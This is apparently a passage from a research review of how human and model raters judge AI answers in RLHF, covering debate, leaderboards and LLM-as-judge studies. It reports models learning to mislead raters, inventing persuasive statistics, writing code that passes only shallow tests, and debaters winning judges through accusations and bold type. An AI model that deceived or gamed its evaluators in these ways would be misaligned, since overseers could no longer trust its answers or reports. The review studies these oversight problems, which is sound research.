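The authoritative answers contained the most errors, but raters marked the fewest of these answers as wrong. Even if every answer they marked was wrong, they caught fewer than one in ten of the errors in authoritative answers, compared with just over half in cautious ones. These shares are rough because the researchers checked only about 60 answers of each kind. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which partly explains why they contained fewer errors.

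Lack of domain expertise is not the whole explanation. The researchers were not specialists in sloe gin or household products either, and raters were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Raters earned 60 pence to check each pair of answers for a list of errors, so they had little reason to spend long on any one claim.

Raters also let their general opinion of an answer affect their view of its facts. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a different question. The raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although its facts had not changed. In a separate experiment, people gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5. A refusal to answer lowered this score the most, while a factual error lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such scores would penalize factual errors fairly lightly.

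### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on small models in which wrong answers became more convincing after RLHF. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage but only three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the other task, students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

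The table shows how often raters approved answers that were wrong.

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41% | 65% |
| Reading, general preference votes | 47% | 70% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, raters' overall error rate rose from 43% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. After RLHF, the reading model invented statistics that raters found persuasive, and its arguments were less often self-contradictory. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests raters tried.

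These raters could read English or write Python well but had too little time to use the skill fully, so they were not non-experts in the usual sense. A rushed expert may therefore reward the same things as a non-expert.

The reading results have a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed for a correct answer. The reward model did not receive the passage. The first model could therefore learn to give answers that sounded right, but could rarely learn to give correct ones.

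Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preference votes, fuller passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was gaining reward by getting worse at the task. They did not repeat the human ratings or retrain the programming model, for which the code had cut off about a third of the problems.

Wen and colleagues say in their reply, which appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. This is a fair defence of that choice, because a reward model that cannot see the passage is much like a rater who cannot check a claim. But it doesn't justify cutting the text that the first model had to answer from, and the original paper had described its methods as standard practice.

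The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence of what happens when neither the model nor its judge can find the right answer, but poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, their models became more accurate and misled raters far less often.

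### Style on public leaderboards

Public votes are also a common way to compare finished models. On the Chatbot Arena website, users type a question, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. Wen and colleagues point out that such votes often come from anonymous, untrained people who spend about a minute on them.

Long answers have an advantage in this kind of vote. Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer answers up to the point where the text became repetitive. Since 2024, the Arena's operators have used a statistical model to estimate how much length, headings, bold type and lists affect votes, independently of which model wrote the answer. In 2025, they made a ranking adjusted for these effects the default.

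Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes, so its odds of winning are 1.5, and its answers are longer than its rivals'. If the extra length alone multiplies those odds by 1.3, the odds adjusted for length are 1.5/1.3, or about 1.15, which is a win rate of about 54%.

This adjustment removes some of the reward for padding, but only for features that a program can count. It does not check facts or detect unjustified confidence. It can also unfairly lower a model's score when its answers are longer because they include a necessary warning. The adjusted score is still a preference judgement, even in subjects such as medicine.

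### Skilled outsiders with web access

More time and a web browser may not be enough for raters who lack domain expertise. GPQA, published in 2023, is a set of 448 science questions, each with four possible answers. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions and tried to make them impossible to look up. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), other specialists in the same field got 65% right, or 74% after allowing for mistakes they recognised later. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they spent over 30 minutes per question on average and could use the web.

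Guessing would give a score of 25%. If people guess whenever they don't know the answer, those who score 34% know about 12% of the answers, and those who score 65% know about 53%. Half an hour of searching therefore helped the outsiders very little. Raters who compare two written answers may do somewhat better, because the explanations give them something to check, but they rarely have half an hour.

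Researchers often test models on GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions in GPQA. Both specialists who tried each question got it right and most outsiders got it wrong, so comparing the two groups on Diamond alone would exaggerate the gap.

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the questions came out. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that models now succeed at science questions of this kind. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 49 of 50 unpublished physics calculations, which suggests that models have moved far beyond such multiple-choice tests. Replacing lay raters with specialists is therefore no longer a complete solution, because on many questions the specialists now know less than the model they are rating.

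### Two models arguing before a judge

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent could expose them.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with two-choice questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, but the judge could not read it. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. For comparison, some judges heard from a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

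| Help for the judge | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

With debate, the human judges were nearly as accurate as people who had read the story, who got at least 89% right in earlier research. Judges who could ask the debaters questions did no better than those who only read the debate. Khan and colleagues also made the arguments more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions and choosing the most convincing. This made model judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. Choosing the most convincing argument helped advisers more when they were wrong, and a single adviser had no opponent to object.

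The judges had not read the stories being debated, but they could follow quotations from them, whereas someone who hasn't studied physics may not understand the evidence in a debate about black holes. Khan and colleagues also say that their results depend on verified quotations. Without them, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. The human judges were also a selected group, since only 21 of the 30 recruits passed a trial that assessed the quality of their explanations and their agreement with others.

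### Debate results from 2025 and 2026

Debate has helped judges less, and less reliably, when they needed more than access to a text they hadn't seen. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, on which many already had strong opinions. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life. In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a topic and another argued for a false one. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

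The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks because the judges started below chance. If the debate had only confused them into choosing at random, their accuracy would still have risen to 50%, more than half of the improvement. The five human experiments had about 100 judges each on average, so the margin of error on 57.6% is about ten points, and these judges may have ended up only slightly better than chance. The best result came from combining several people's votes and weighting some more heavily, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

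When panels of copies of one model discussed an answer, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

Among single model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models were far more accurate before reading a debate than people were after reading one. For topics like these, asking GPT-5.2 directly would work better than having an untrained person judge a debate. Debate would be more useful for questions that neither the person nor the available model judge can answer.

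A judge's lack of confidence may explain why a single adviser helps so little. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models were equally persuasive arguing for truth or for falsehood when the listener was unsure. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. But people were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

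Elasky and colleagues describe more specifically when debate works, using programs and logic puzzles whose answers a computer can check. One model proposed a solution, a second model (the critic) agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of the five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. When debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said instead of checking it. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule. Lay raters may struggle to check objections, because this often takes knowledge they lack.

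Nearly all the benefit in these tests came from the critic's first statement, so further rounds mostly wasted computing. Rebuttals may matter more during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate to train a model, with another model as the judge. RLAIF is a form of RLHF in which AI does the rating, and reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the developers wanted. Training with a deliberately weakened judge that saw a rebuttal worked nearly as well as training with a normal judge that didn't. But the debater also used its rebuttal to accuse its opponent and to write in bold type and capitals, which could win over a judge without giving it better grounds for a decision.

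### Models as raters

Model raters are cheap and not limited by time, so developers increasingly use them in place of people. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's choices with those of ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group read 25 questions in its own field, with one answer by GPT-4o and one by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and chose the better answer. Ten lay people per field then did the same. The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with each group; chance agreement would be about 50%.

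| Group and instruction to GPT-4 | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, ordinary instruction | 64% | 60% |
| Specialists, "act as an expert" | 68% | 64% |
| Lay people, ordinary instruction | 80% | 80% |
| Lay people, "act as an expert" | 76% | 76% |

The specialists agreed with one another 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health, so GPT-4's agreement with them was not far below what one could expect from another specialist. GPT-4 agreed more often with the lay people, though. Szymanski and colleagues report that this difference was highly significant, but each field had only 25 questions. If the percentages are shares of those questions, as the multiples of 4% suggest, the difference is four questions in dietetics and five in mental health. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert changed its agreement by one question each time.

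The explanations are more informative. GPT-4 tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one, whereas the specialists often preferred a short answer that a patient could follow. One psychologist objected strongly to an answer that told someone with a few vague symptoms what condition they probably had. GPT-4 did not flag serious faults like this.

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in a much larger comparison. The researchers assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 sets of texts that people had already judged for qualities such as fluency, coherence and safety, and had 11 models judge the same texts. When the judgements were ratings on a scale, every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts.

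Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features, but they call this explanation speculative. Another explanation might be that the experts rated different texts, often for harder tasks, so a model could agree less with them even if it shared none of the non-experts' habits. The dietetics study avoided this problem by having experts and non-experts rate the same texts.

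One of the 20 sets tests surface features directly by including answers that look good but don't follow the user's instructions. On ordinary examples, GPT-4o agreed with people at a kappa of 0.84 (chance is 0), but this fell to 0.58 on the misleading ones. For Mixtral 8x7B, a smaller model, agreement fell from 0.54 to 0.06. These models are now old, and the gap between them suggests that better models are harder to mislead in this way.

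A model trained on non-experts' preferences could repeat their errors when it is used as a judge. If raters rewarded detail and confidence, the model has learned that good answers are detailed and confident, and it may apply the same standard to other models' answers. A developer who trains a new model on its ratings then passes on the original raters' preferences. More ratings from the same model would not correct the error, because they would all share it.

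Neither study traced the agreement with lay people to RLHF. Models also learn from vast amounts of text by non-specialists before anyone rates their answers. Their judgments don't always match the public's, either. Claude 3 Opus came much closer than non-expert readers did to magazine editors' rankings of poems. Developers have also changed their methods since 2024. Elasky and colleagues write that training in subjects without checkable answers now relies substantially on ratings by human experts, models, or both. For programs and mathematics, developers can reward answers that pass a test or a proof checker, without relying on a rater's taste.

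A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one on lay people's choices and one on specialists' choices between the same answers, then have both judge new answers in the specialists' field. If the copy trained on lay choices missed errors that the other caught, the lay ratings would be the likely cause.
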